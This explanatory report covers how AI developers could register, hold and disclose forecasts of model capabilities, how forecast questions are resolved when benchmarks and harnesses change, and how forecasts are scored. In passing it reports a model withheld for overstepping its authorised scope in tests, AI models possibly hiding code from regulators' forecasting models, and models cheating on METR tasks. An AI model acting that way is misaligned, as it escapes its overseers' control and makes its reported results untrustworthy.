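Even a bare forecast can give away the facts behind it. Take the invented scaling law from the section on developers' forecasts, L(C) = 0.1C^(−0.15) + 1, where C = 1 is the compute of a model with a loss of 1.10. If the developer forecasts a loss of 1.05 for its next model, a competitor who knows the law can solve for C:

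C = (0.1 / 0.05)^(1/0.15) ≈ 100

The competitor now knows that the next run will use about 100 times as much compute. A forecast of a benchmark score reveals less, because post-training and the harness also affect the score.

### Reasons to hide a forecast and reasons to publish it

OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for withholding the technical details of GPT-4. The concern about competition is fair, because finding out which training methods work is expensive and a competitor who reads about them gets the benefit free.

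The safety reason applies most to forecasts of dangerous capabilities. If a company announces in January that by June its next model will probably be able to break into the control systems of power stations, criminals and hostile governments learn which company to steal the model from, and roughly when. *Declare and Justify* proposes that developers publish the assumptions behind their safety tests, except for anything that would alert malicious actors to a new kind of threat. This risk doesn't justify hiding every such forecast. OpenAI told the public what Astra might be able to do, so it evidently considered a general warning safe enough.

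Privacy may also make forecasts more honest. If a forecast will soon be published, the company's lawyers and publicists will want to read it first. They may remove whatever is alarming or specific, or inflate the forecast to impress investors.

Abaluck (2026) argues in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* that AI companies have too little reason to prevent a disaster because they would bear only part of the harm. Regulators therefore need up-to-date information of their own. Outside forecasters would also benefit from this information, because they often have to guess a model's training compute.

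Forecasts would also build a track record that outsiders could check, but only if they were eventually published. *Declare and Justify* noted in 2024 that evaluators had no track record, and that there might be few generations of models left in which to establish one before models became dangerous.

Secrecy and disclosure conflict less than they appear to, because a developer could often reveal a forecast soon after the model's release and keep the supporting facts secret. A forecast that a model will score 60 percent loses most of its commercial value once the developer publishes the real score, but the compute and training methods behind the forecast may be worth hiding for years.

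### What the public registries allow

The Center for Open Science, a charity, runs the Open Science Framework (OSF), where OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts. According to OSF's *Registration and Preregistration FAQ’s*, a registration is a frozen copy that nobody can edit or delete. Its author can publish it at once or embargo it for up to four years, after which it becomes public automatically. The Center introduced this rule in June 2015 but let authors keep older private registrations private, as it explained in *Important Update to Registrations on OSF*.

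But authors can withdraw a registration. According to *Withdraw a Registration*, this permanently removes the form and the attached files. The title, contributors, dates and description stay online, along with any reason the author gave for the withdrawal. A developer could erase an embarrassing forecast but couldn't hide that it had registered something. The instructions cover public registrations, which outsiders may already have copied. If authors can also withdraw embargoed registrations, a forecast could disappear before any outsider had read it.

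A developer could guard against this by making an outside evaluator one of the registration's administrators. All administrators have to approve a withdrawal, and any of them can cancel it. The evaluator would have to watch its email, because OSF withdraws the registration automatically if nobody responds within 48 hours. All administrators also have to approve ending an embargo early, according to *End an Embargo Early (Registrations)*, so neither party could publish the forecast early without the other.

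OSF's approval process leaves another small gap. After an author submits a registration, an administrator can reject it and return it to draft. If nobody acts, OSF approves it after 48 hours. Someone who submitted a forecast the evening before a launch could wait for the result and cancel the forecast if it was bad. Approving the registration right after submitting it closes the gap.

Some organisations run their own moderated registries on OSF. Their moderators decide whether to accept submissions and withdrawals, and can force a withdrawal, according to *Submit to a Branded Registry*. A research group could set up such a registry for AI forecasts and refuse every request to withdraw a forecast. The moderators would see whatever developers submitted, so a cautious developer would submit only a hash of the forecast and leave the full text with somebody else.

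A registry also has to still be operating on the opening date. In *OSF is Changing*, the Center for Open Science says it would need $4 million to $5 million a year to keep OSF in its current form and can't expect to raise it. OSF will stop accepting new projects from November 16, 2026, and existing projects will become read-only after February 19, 2027. The Center expects to remove private projects eventually, with 12 months' notice. Registrations will continue, so a developer should file a confidential forecast as a registration rather than store it in a private project, and keep a copy elsewhere.

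AsPredicted, run by the Wharton Credibility Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, gives authors much more control. They answer nine questions and receive a dated PDF with its own web address. According to ZBW's *Three in One for Open Science* (2025), the document stays private unless an author publishes it, and nobody can change it after that. The site has no searchable directory, according to ZBW's *AsPredicted*, so outsiders can't count how many forecasts a company has registered there.

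Uri Simonsohn, one of the site's creators, defends letting authors keep the registrations of unpublished studies private forever. *The file-drawer problem is unfixable, and that's OK* (Simonsohn, 2016) argues that researchers don't have the resources to run and hide many failed studies. If an effect doesn't exist, only about 1 study in 20 will appear to find it by chance, so a paper with four successful studies would need about 80 attempts, 76 of them hidden.

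Simonsohn's argument works for experiments because they take a lot of work, but forecasts take almost none. He says the form takes five minutes to fill in, so a forecaster could register 20 conflicting predictions in under two hours, publish the best one and keep the other 19 private forever.

Simonsohn also doubts that public registries do much to expose failures, because people don't report their results. About 90 percent of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of medical trials, had no results there a year after they ended. OSF's record looks better, though over a longer period. *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared* examined 169 studies registered by November 2017 and found that researchers had publicly shared 104 of them at least four years later. It also found that the automatic end of the embargo substantially increased how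 many studies other scientists could learn about. A similar deadline would make failed forecasts public, but somebody would still have to find the outcomes and score the forecasts.

### Developers, evaluators, auditors and platforms

A developer that holds its own forecasts doesn't have to share secrets with anyone, and it can score forecasts for models it never releases. But nobody outside the developer can make it publish a failure or even finish the scoring, as OpenAI's unscored forecasts for GPT-5.5 show.

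An outside evaluator with staff inside the company could check what the developer knew, which no registry can do. If a forecaster claims to have seen no results on a test, the evaluator could look for earlier runs of that test in the company's logs. The evaluator's contract would need to give it the right to publish the forecast on a fixed date. Evaluators depend on developers for access, so they have a reason not to insist on embarrassing disclosures. If the evaluator also runs the tests, different employees should hold the forecast so that the testers don't know which result the developer expects.

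An auditor doesn't need to understand the model as well as an evaluator does, because it only has to confirm that the company fixed its forecasts by the stated date, opened all of them and followed its own scoring rule. It could do this without publishing any of their text. An auditor can't usually force a company to publish anything, but it can refuse to certify the record. Companies normally choose and pay their auditors, which weakens that threat.

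Forecasting platforms have the most practice at writing precise questions and scoring the answers. A platform such as Metaculus could keep a developer's forecast hidden until a question closed, then score it alongside everyone else's to show whether inside knowledge had helped. However, the platform's staff might be able to read the forecast before then. A prediction market would be an especially bad choice because its customers could make money from a leak.

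### What regulators receive

The EU comes closest to requiring forecasts by law. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the text on an unofficial website. Developers of the most capable models who sign must write a safety framework that defines tiers of serious risk. For each risk with tiers, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

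The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other developers. The developer has to explain its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. For hacking, a company might make a scorable forecast by giving a 20 percent chance of reaching the next tier by June 2027, 50 percent by the end of 2027 and 80 percent by the end of 2028. METR (2025) offers companies a template for these frameworks, with a section for estimated timelines.

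The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, receives the unredacted framework within five business days after the company confirms it. When the company puts a model on the market, it must also give the Office a Model Report describing the model's architecture, training method and data. The report must outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and how later models may differ in capability and behaviour. It should also include any scaling laws the company has found that suggest new ways to improve models, if they matter for managing the risks. The Office therefore gets many of the facts an outside forecaster would want, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires it to keep trade secrets confidential.

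Companies must review their framework at least once a year after release and record the date and reason for every change. The AI Office could compare successive versions to see how a company's estimates had changed. But the clauses on estimates and reviews, though they make both mandatory, don't require anyone to compare an old estimate with what happened. The Code also treats information about future plans as subject to change. This is reasonable for a business plan, but it lets a company drop a forecast without explaining why it failed.

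The AI Office may not have the staff to score the estimates. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter warned that following the frontier of AI development was nobody's job there, and recommended a foresight unit. Scoring the companies' timelines would suit such a unit. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the Office discussed with signatories how data on models' real-world use could supplement pre-release tests. The same data could also show whether forecasts of misbehaviour were right. The summary doesn't mention the timeline estimates.

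California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also creates a confidential channel. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The assessments cover models the company already has. The law doesn't require a forecast of the next model, so the state has no capability forecasts to score.

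Abaluck proposes that the regulator make the forecasts itself. A government agency, or a contractor working for it, would run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each model would estimate the probability of events such as a biological disaster over periods from one month to a year. If the probabilities were high, the regulator would step in, most naturally by pausing development until they fell.

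If the agency used Anthropic's Claude to read OpenAI's code, Anthropic might find a way to learn what was in it. Abaluck would run the forecasting models on secure computers with no outgoing network connection. Only the probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator would leave. This protects the code fairly well, but the probabilities could still be revealing. If one company's figure jumped from 2 to 15 percent in a week, anyone who saw it would guess that the company had made a breakthrough.

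Developers would also have a strong reason to hide information from a system that could halt their work. Abaluck proposes regular audits, heavy fines and, for deliberate concealment, criminal charges. He concedes that AI models might hide code from the forecasting models, and that regulators probably couldn't prevent this entirely.

### Comparing the holders

| Holder | What it can see | Whether it can force a forecast open | Conflict of interest | If the developer never releases the model |
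|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything | Nobody outside can force it | Failures embarrass it | It can score the forecast but needn't tell anyone |
| OSF | Whatever the author files, even just a hash | Yes, when the embargo ends, unless the author has withdrawn it | Little | The text still opens, but the result may stay secret |
| AsPredicted | Whatever the author files | No | Little | The forecast can stay private for ever |
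| Outside evaluator | Whatever its contract allows | Only if its contract allows | It needs the developer's goodwill | It can score the forecast if it has the internal results |
| Auditor | The records it inspects | No, but it can refuse to certify | The developer usually pays it | It can check a score that the developer worked out privately |
| Forecasting platform | The forecast and public results | Yes, if its rules allow | It may want the developer as a customer | It usually has no result to score |
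| Regulator | Whatever the law requires | It can read the forecast, but confidentiality rules may prevent publication | Political pressure | It can score the forecast if the law gives it the internal results |

Leaving out unreleased models can make a developer's forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the developer may cancel the models that surprised it. Suppose a company forecasts one test score for each of ten models. It misses by 3 points on eight of them and by 20 on two that turn out alarmingly capable, and it responsibly shelves those two. The average miss over all ten is 6.4 points, but the public sees only the eight released models, where the average is 3.

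The EU's Model Report doesn't solve this problem, because a company has to submit one only for a model it puts on the market. An embedded evaluator could solve it if the evaluator's contract covered cancelled models.

Abaluck's forecasts have a related problem. One example is the probability of a disaster that kills at least a million people if OpenAI deploys a future GPT-7 without enhanced biological safeguards. If the regulator sees a high probability and blocks the deployment, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right. He therefore proposes having the same forecasting models also predict more frequent events, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and judging them on those. This is a sensible check, but skill at predicting release dates may not carry over to predicting catastrophes.

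### A layered arrangement

A developer could combine several holders, so that outsiders don't have to trust any one of them completely. An invented Company X might proceed like this:

1. On the first day of each quarter, it publishes a hash of its forecasts for the models it is developing. It also states how many forecasts there are, who holds the text and the latest date on which the holder will open it.
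2. It gives the holder two separate documents. One contains the forecasts, the tests and the scoring rules, and the other contains supporting facts such as compute and data. Each has its own hash and nonce.
3. The holder checks both documents against the published hashes, rejects any forecast too vague to score, and looks in the company's logs for results that its forecasters might already have seen.
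4. The holder publishes the forecasts 30 days after the system card comes out, or 18 months after Company X sealed them, whichever is earlier. The supporting facts stay confidential.
5. If publishing a particular forecast would help attackers, a regulator can postpone it for up to a year. In the meantime, the holder publishes the number of postponed forecasts and their average score.
6. If Company X cancels a model, the holder scores the forecasts using the company's internal results.

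Publishing hashes on a regular schedule matters because competitors could infer from an unscheduled one that a large training run was about to begin. Keeping the forecasts and the supporting facts in separate documents lets the holder prove what Company X predicted without revealing how much compute the company used. An embedded evaluator would be the best holder because it could inspect the logs. The company could also place the forecasts, without the supporting facts, under an OSF embargo in case the evaluator lost its access.

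Company X could still weaken the arrangement by choosing what to forecast. If it expects to be badly wrong about hacking, it can seal 20 forecasts about mathematics and none about hacking. The holder could prevent this by requiring a forecast for every dangerous capability that the company tested for its last system card.

The evaluator can't fully verify what the forecasters knew. Logs record who opened a file of test results, but not who heard about the results in conversation. Forecasts made before training begins largely avoid this problem, since there are no results to discuss yet.

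Every additional holder of a forecast could leak it. The evaluator's staff would know what a leading company expected of its next model months before the public did, so the contract should bar them from betting and limit how many of them can read the text.

Postponement could also become routine. A company can describe almost any forecast about hacking or biology as dangerous, and an unsure regulator will tend to agree. A government that wants to use a model for hacking has another reason to keep the forecast secret. Publishing the number of postponed forecasts would at least show whether the regulator was granting every request.

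A company that joins voluntarily can leave after its first bad score. The EU could make leaving harder by requiring scores for the timeline estimates that signatories already have to write. The AI Office could then publish each company's score while keeping the estimates confidential.

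## Resolving predictions when models, benchmarks or test set-ups change

Once a holder opens a forecast, somebody has to compare it with what happened. This is simple if the developer releases the model under the expected name and one organisation runs a single, unchanged test on it. But in 2026, OpenAI shelved a model shortly before its planned release, Epoch AI rewrote a benchmark that people had already bet on, and some models received two or three very different scores on the same test.

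### What a question has to fix

A benchmark score depends on much more than the model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes it, in slightly simplified notation, as

Y = h(θ; b, v, p, r, j) + ε

Here θ is the model's ability at the time of the test, b is the benchmark, v is its version, p is the protocol (the prompts and harness), r is the computing budget during the test, j is the judge that marks the answers, and ε is random error. A forecaster who names only the model and the benchmark leaves someone else to choose v, p, r and j later.

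In August 2026, someone might have asked, "Will OpenAI's next big model beat 65 percent on ARC-AGI-3 this year?" ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize foundation, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules by playing. The table shows how to repair the question.

| Point to fix | What the weak question leaves open | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | What counts as "next" and "big" | The first model that OpenAI sells to ChatGPT subscribers after September 1, 2026, and describes at launch as its most capable, whatever its name |
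| Version | Whether new or corrected games count | The unpublished "Semi-Private" games as they stood on September 1 |
| Harness and budget | What the model may remember, use and spend | The standard harness that ARC Prize had published by September 1, with up to $50,000 per run |
| Who runs it | OpenAI or ARC Prize | ARC Prize |
| Time window | Whether a January score for a December release counts | Release by December 31, and a score within 60 days of release |
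| Statistic | The best score, the average, or the default setting | The highest score at any reasoning setting, as displayed on the 60th day |
| Void | What happens if there is no score | Void if OpenAI releases no such model or ARC Prize publishes no such score in time |

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The model scored 62.7 percent under these conditions, so the repaired question resolves as No. The weak question has no clear answer, because ARC Prize also gave Astra a score of 99.9 percent.

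Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, comes close to this standard with two forecasting questions about Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test of 2,500 questions. *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) specifies the dashboard, column and time of day (about 5 p.m. Eastern) for reading the score. *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026) also includes rules for ties and company mergers.

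### Models that change names or never appear

Metaculus asked forecasters in *Will AI capabilities plateau with the next generation* whether progress in language models would stall. They gave a 20 percent chance of a plateau for "Claude 4 Opus", 18 percent for "Gemini 2 Ultra" and 9 percent for GPT-5. OpenAI did release a GPT-5, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a name close enough to treat as the same model. Google released several Gemini 2 models but never a Gemini 2 Ultra. A resolver could void that part of the question, leave it open indefinitely, or judge Gemini 2.5 Pro instead, which might be unfair to forecasters who had a larger model in mind.

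A similar problem arose on Manifold, where people mostly bet play money. In July 2025, the creator of the market *Will Claude 3.5 Opus have a higher Chat Arena Elo than GPT-5* ruled that successors such as Opus 4 would not count, which left traders betting on a model that Anthropic never released.

Other question writers planned for name changes. In Manifold's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 METR 50% time horizon*, Sonnet 4.7 counts if Anthropic skips 4.6, but Sonnet 5 does not. A market on Claude Mythos includes any Claude model that Anthropic ranks above Opus, whatever its name. The Mythos rule is safer because a company can rename a model more easily than it can change the model's place in its range.

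One name can also cover several models. For the Manifold question *Will GPT-5.1 have a longer METR time horizon than Gemini 3*, the creator decided to count the best result from each family and to wait for more Gemini 3 variants if the first result was too short to settle the question. This rule is reasonable, but it favours whichever company offers more variants, since each variant is another chance at a high score.

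A naming rule can't resolve a prediction about a model's public scores if the company withholds the model. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Anyone who had forecast its public scores for that autumn had no published results to check against, although OpenAI probably had many of the scores.

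### Corrected and abandoned benchmarks

Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath on June 12, 2026, to fix errors in 42 percent of its problems. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Two of the remaining 43 are public, so Epoch normally scores models on the other 41.

A correction like this can change a model's score a lot without any change in the model. A trader on Manifold reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 38 percent of the old Tier 4, which is 18 of 48 private problems. If it had failed all seven of the removed problems, its score would rise to 18 out of 41, or 44 percent. If it had also failed all 12 corrected problems only because of the errors in them, its score would rise to 30 out of 41, or 73 percent.

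Traders had suspected errors before the revision. One on Manifold argued that a FrontierMath score of 90 percent was much less likely than 80 percent, because about a tenth of the problems had faulty questions or answers. That trader was partly forecasting the quality of the answer key. If all 19 faults in Tier 4 had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a model that answered every problem correctly would have scored only 62 percent.

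Forecasting platforms handled the new version differently. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part of its *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, probably because of the revision, and kept the parts on three other benchmarks. AI Digest's 2026 survey instead uses an updated version if it has "comparable difficulty", and Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* reproduces that rule. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Epoch found similar rankings on the new version but higher scores for all models. Resolvers might disagree about whether that counts as comparable difficulty. Their decision could determine the outcome, because OpenAI later reported 98 percent for Astra, and traders had at one point given only a 4 percent chance to a score of 90 or more.

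A question that specified only "version 1" would still have been ambiguous, because Epoch AI changed some scores within that version. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the smaller repairs that led to version 1.1.4. For one problem, Epoch corrected the wording, reran the problem on every model that had scored over 10 percent on Tier 4, and adjusted their scores. Each of the 48 problems is worth about two percentage points, enough to reverse the outcome of a close bet.

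People can also abandon a benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 percent of these (about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models' training data included some of the problems. A model that has memorised the expected solution can pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail, so a score near 90 percent could partly reflect memorisation. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

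If developers stop publishing scores on a benchmark, a question about its highest published score still has an answer, but that answer stops changing. A forecast of "no change" then turns out correct for a reason unrelated to AI progress.

### One model, several scores

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each harness at six levels of reasoning effort. A forecast of 65 percent could be nearly right or badly wrong, depending on which of these results is used to score it.

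| Harness and reasoning effort | Score | Error of a 65 percent forecast | Did Astra beat 65 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum | 62.7% | 2.3 points too high | No |
| Standard, medium | 38.6% | 26.4 points too high | No |
| Standard, low | 17.5% | 47.5 points too high | No |
| Provider Adapter, none | 96.7% | 31.7 points too low | Yes |
| Provider Adapter, high | 99.9% | 34.9 points too low | Yes |

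A spending limit would also have affected the answer. Every run with the Standard harness cost more than $26,000, while four of the six runs with the Provider Adapter cost less than $20,000. Under a $20,000 limit, only scores above 98 percent would have counted.

Both harnesses are useful because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Question writers had five weeks' warning that the choice of harness would matter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, describes how the company raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent by preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations.

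Press reports are a poor basis for resolving such questions. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from a different harness, Standard. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison. The same mistake could spoil a "no change" baseline, which has to come from the same harness as the outcome.

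METR's three estimates of Sol's time horizon, which differ in how they treat cheating, cause even more trouble for a forecast of 20 hours.

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval | Error of a 20-hour forecast | Did Sol exceed 20 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 1.8× too high | No |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 3.6× too low | Yes |
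| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | At least 13.5× too low | Yes |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, so a question that specified its standard method would resolve at 11.3 hours. But the interval around that estimate runs from 5 to 40 hours, and 20 hours is well inside it. A resolver who declares the forecast wrong may be penalizing the forecaster for noise in the test. To avoid this, the question could become void if the top of the interval is more than, say, four times the bottom. Sol's would be void under that rule, because the top of its interval is eight times the bottom.

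Traders on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* at one point gave a 53 percent chance that the year's longest horizon would exceed 20 hours. The rules named METR as the source, didn't mention cheating, and let the creator resolve each threshold as soon as a model passed it. Resolving early is risky because METR can revise its estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell from 14.5 hours to about 12, so a creator who had already resolved "more than 14 hours" as Yes would have paid the wrong traders.

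The choice of statistic can matter as much as the choice of score. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* fits a line to the logarithms of all the record-setting horizons in a 12-month period. Suppose the records are 5 hours at the start, 6 hours after nine months and 20 hours after twelve. The first and last values alone give a doubling time of 6.0 months, while the fitted line gives 7.4 months because it also reflects the slow progress in between. Several traders in the comments were unsure which calculation applied, even though the method was in the survey's rules.

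### Costa's audit of the public record

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public evidence would not support his planned method. His audit covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, results and corrections, up to August 12, 2026.

Only seven of the 62 systems had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including all those released in 2026. None of the 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a METR horizon. Companies decide what to disclose, so the gaps are not random, and a curve relating compute to time horizon in those seven systems could be misleading about the rest.

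Costa also examined what happens when a benchmark changes. In January 2026 METR enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains. Costa compared seven models measured on both suites and found

log₂(new horizon) = α + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon),

where α is a constant. If the new suite had simply raised every horizon by the same percentage, the multiplier would be 1. At 1.206, two models whose old horizons differed by a factor of 4 have new ones that differ by a factor of 4^1.206, or about 5.3. A trend that doubled every seven months on the old suite would double every 5.8 months on the new one, although no model had improved. Someone who forecast the doubling time before the change could therefore lose because METR had added tasks.

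The size of this effect is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval for the multiplier of 1.02 to 1.39. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10 percent departure from 1 would take about 31 shared models. For another pair of tests, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, the multiplier was close to 1 on one mathematical scale and close to 2 on another. An analyst could therefore make the two tests look more or less compatible by choosing the scale.

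In Costa's record, 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73 percent, came from METR. A fault in METR's tasks could affect all 52, so they aren't 52 independent checks. But his sample, which he warns isn't a census, probably exaggerates this dependence on METR. He chose systems partly for an analysis of compute and capability, and 26 of them have two METR horizons each, at 50 and 80 percent success, which would account for all 52 results. Counting each model once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58 percent.

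### Freezing a test or following its updates

The simplest protection against a changing benchmark is to freeze the version, the harness and the marking rules, so that forecasters know exactly what they are predicting. But evaluators have little reason to run new models on a test they know is faulty, so the question may never be resolved.

A developer can solve this problem more easily than an outsider. If it registers a forecast for its own model, it can keep a copy of the test and run the old version once, even if everyone else has switched to a new one. Outside forecasters who depend on a public leaderboard usually have to accept changes to the test. They can ask the resolver to convert new scores to the old scale, but Costa's figures suggest that a precise conversion needs 20 to 30 models tested on both versions. It may be easier to give two forecasts, one for the current version and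 one for any replacement.

The question must also set a deadline for evaluators to produce a score. Eli Lifland's forecast sheet for GPT-4.5 allowed six months after release, so that people could test the model properly and improve how they used it. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR* allows two months for METR to publish. A longer window gives independent evaluators more time, but it also lets harness improvements made after the model was finished raise the score. A model can also become unavailable for some tests before a six-month window ends. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it, so outside developers could no longer run it there.

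It is usually best to ask forecasters to predict two scores separately, one within 30 days under the frozen harness and another after six months under any permitted harness. The first prediction is mainly about the model, while the second also tests whether the forecaster can predict how much people will learn to get out of the model.

### Who decides

A resolver needs discretion because nobody can foresee every change. Lifland has the final say on the 2026 survey's benchmark questions. Under the rules for FrontierMath, he may have to decide whether a new version is comparable, whether a model had an unfair advantage over people, how much to reduce a score if the model saw the answers in training, and whether to accept a test that was run after the end of the year.

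He also has to apply a cost limit. Suppose a test has four problems that would cost $100, $200, $400 and $800 to have mathematicians solve, and an AI system solves two of them. Under the rules, the system may spend up to $700, which is $300 for the two cheapest problems plus $200 for each of the two unsolved ones. Somebody has to estimate these costs, even for problems that mathematicians failed to solve.

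A resolver with this much discretion shouldn't have a stake in the outcome. Lifland was both judge and entrant in 2025, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project planned to forecast again in 2026. Even a resolver who makes no forecasts may have to rule against colleagues who do.

Benchmark owners can have conflicts of interest too. Epoch discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. For a question about an OpenAI model, the resolver could count only the problems that OpenAI has not seen.

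Appeals let others correct a resolver's mistakes, but the procedure should not reward people for complaining. The creator of the market on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 promised to resolve it as N/A if there were serious objections to one of his rulings. Manifold cancels all bets on a market that resolves N/A, so traders who expect to lose have a reason to object. A better procedure would give people two weeks to appeal to a second person who had made no forecast on the question. That person could overturn the decision, but would void the question only if the question's rules required it.

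### Void questions and withheld models

Void rules are necessary because questions can often turn out to have no fair answer. In an informal poll, about a dozen METR staff gave an average chance of only around 60 percent that a question about the horizon at the end of 2026 would resolve unambiguously.

Forecasters can handle uncertainty about a release with a conditional question, such as "If the company releases the model by June, will it pass the safety test?" The question is scored only if the company releases the model by then. This is fair as long as the forecaster understands that the question covers only released models, which may differ from the models the company trained.

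Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of passing a safety test. The company releases every model that passes and a third of those that fail. Then

P(pass | release) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3) = 0.875

The right answer to the conditional question is 87.5 percent, even though the model has only a 70 percent chance of passing. Voiding forecasts for unreleased models makes 87.5 percent the right answer even if the question doesn't mention release.

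Withholding models makes yes-or-no forecasts look more accurate than they were, just as it does forecasts of a score. Suppose the company gives each of ten models a 90 percent chance of passing. Seven pass and three fail, and the company withholds two of the failures. The forecasts for those two are void, so the public sees seven passes out of eight, or 87.5 percent, and the forecasts look almost perfect. The true pass rate is 70 percent. A company that withheld every failure would have a public pass rate of 100 percent, however unsafe its models were in testing.

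Voiding every forecast about an unreleased model also discards correct warnings. An outsider who had predicted that GPT-6.1 Astra would overstep its authority in testing would apparently have been right, but would get no credit under this rule.

Scoring such forecasts on the company's internal results would avoid both problems, but this wouldn't work for the repaired ARC-AGI-3 question because ARC Prize has to run the test. For questions like that, forecasters can give a separate probability that the company will release the model, and the resolver can publish the number of void questions with the reason for each. Readers can then work out how much the missing results might matter. In the example with ten models, the two void results mean that the true pass rate could be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent.

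## Scoring the forecasts

The choice of scoring rule can determine which forecasts score best once a resolver has settled what happened. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts beat the "no change" baseline under some reasonable rules and lose to it under others. Unless otherwise noted, the scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

### Yes-or-no questions

The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

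B = (q − y)²

Here q is the stated probability of Yes, and y is 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No. Someone who gives a model an 80 percent chance of passing a test scores 0.04 if it passes and 0.64 if it fails. The logarithmic score uses only the probability given to what happened:

L = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

The same forecast scores 0.22 if the model passes and 1.61 if it fails.

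Both rules are proper. By the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, this means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score, this takes one line to check. If someone believes the probability is p but reports q, their expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

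The last term doesn't depend on q, so the expected penalty is smallest when q = p. The table shows the expected penalties for someone who believes the model has an 80 percent chance.

| Reported probability | Brier | Logarithmic | Plain distance between q and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 0.20 | Infinite | 0.20 |

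Plain distance looks fair, but it rewards this forecaster for claiming to be certain.

The two proper rules differ most on rare events. Suppose one person gives a 1 percent chance that a model will cross a dangerous threshold, another gives a 0.01 percent chance, and the model crosses it. Their Brier scores are almost equal, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores partly because it wants to forecast unlikely but important events. It avoids infinite penalties by accepting only probabilities from 0.1 to 99.9 percent.

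Averaging Brier scores can also hide skill at forecasting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 questions that each have a 50 percent chance of Yes and 50 that each have a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the other questions averages 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good on the other questions averages about 0.10 and appears better, though the first might be far more useful for safety.

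The logarithmic score is more vulnerable to a resolver's mistakes. In a simple model by Paleka and colleagues, forecasters improve their scores by avoiding probabilities near 0 and 100 percent when some outcomes are recorded wrongly. If 2 percent of outcomes are recorded wrongly, forecasters do best by keeping their probabilities between about 4 and 96 percent.

### A prize for first place

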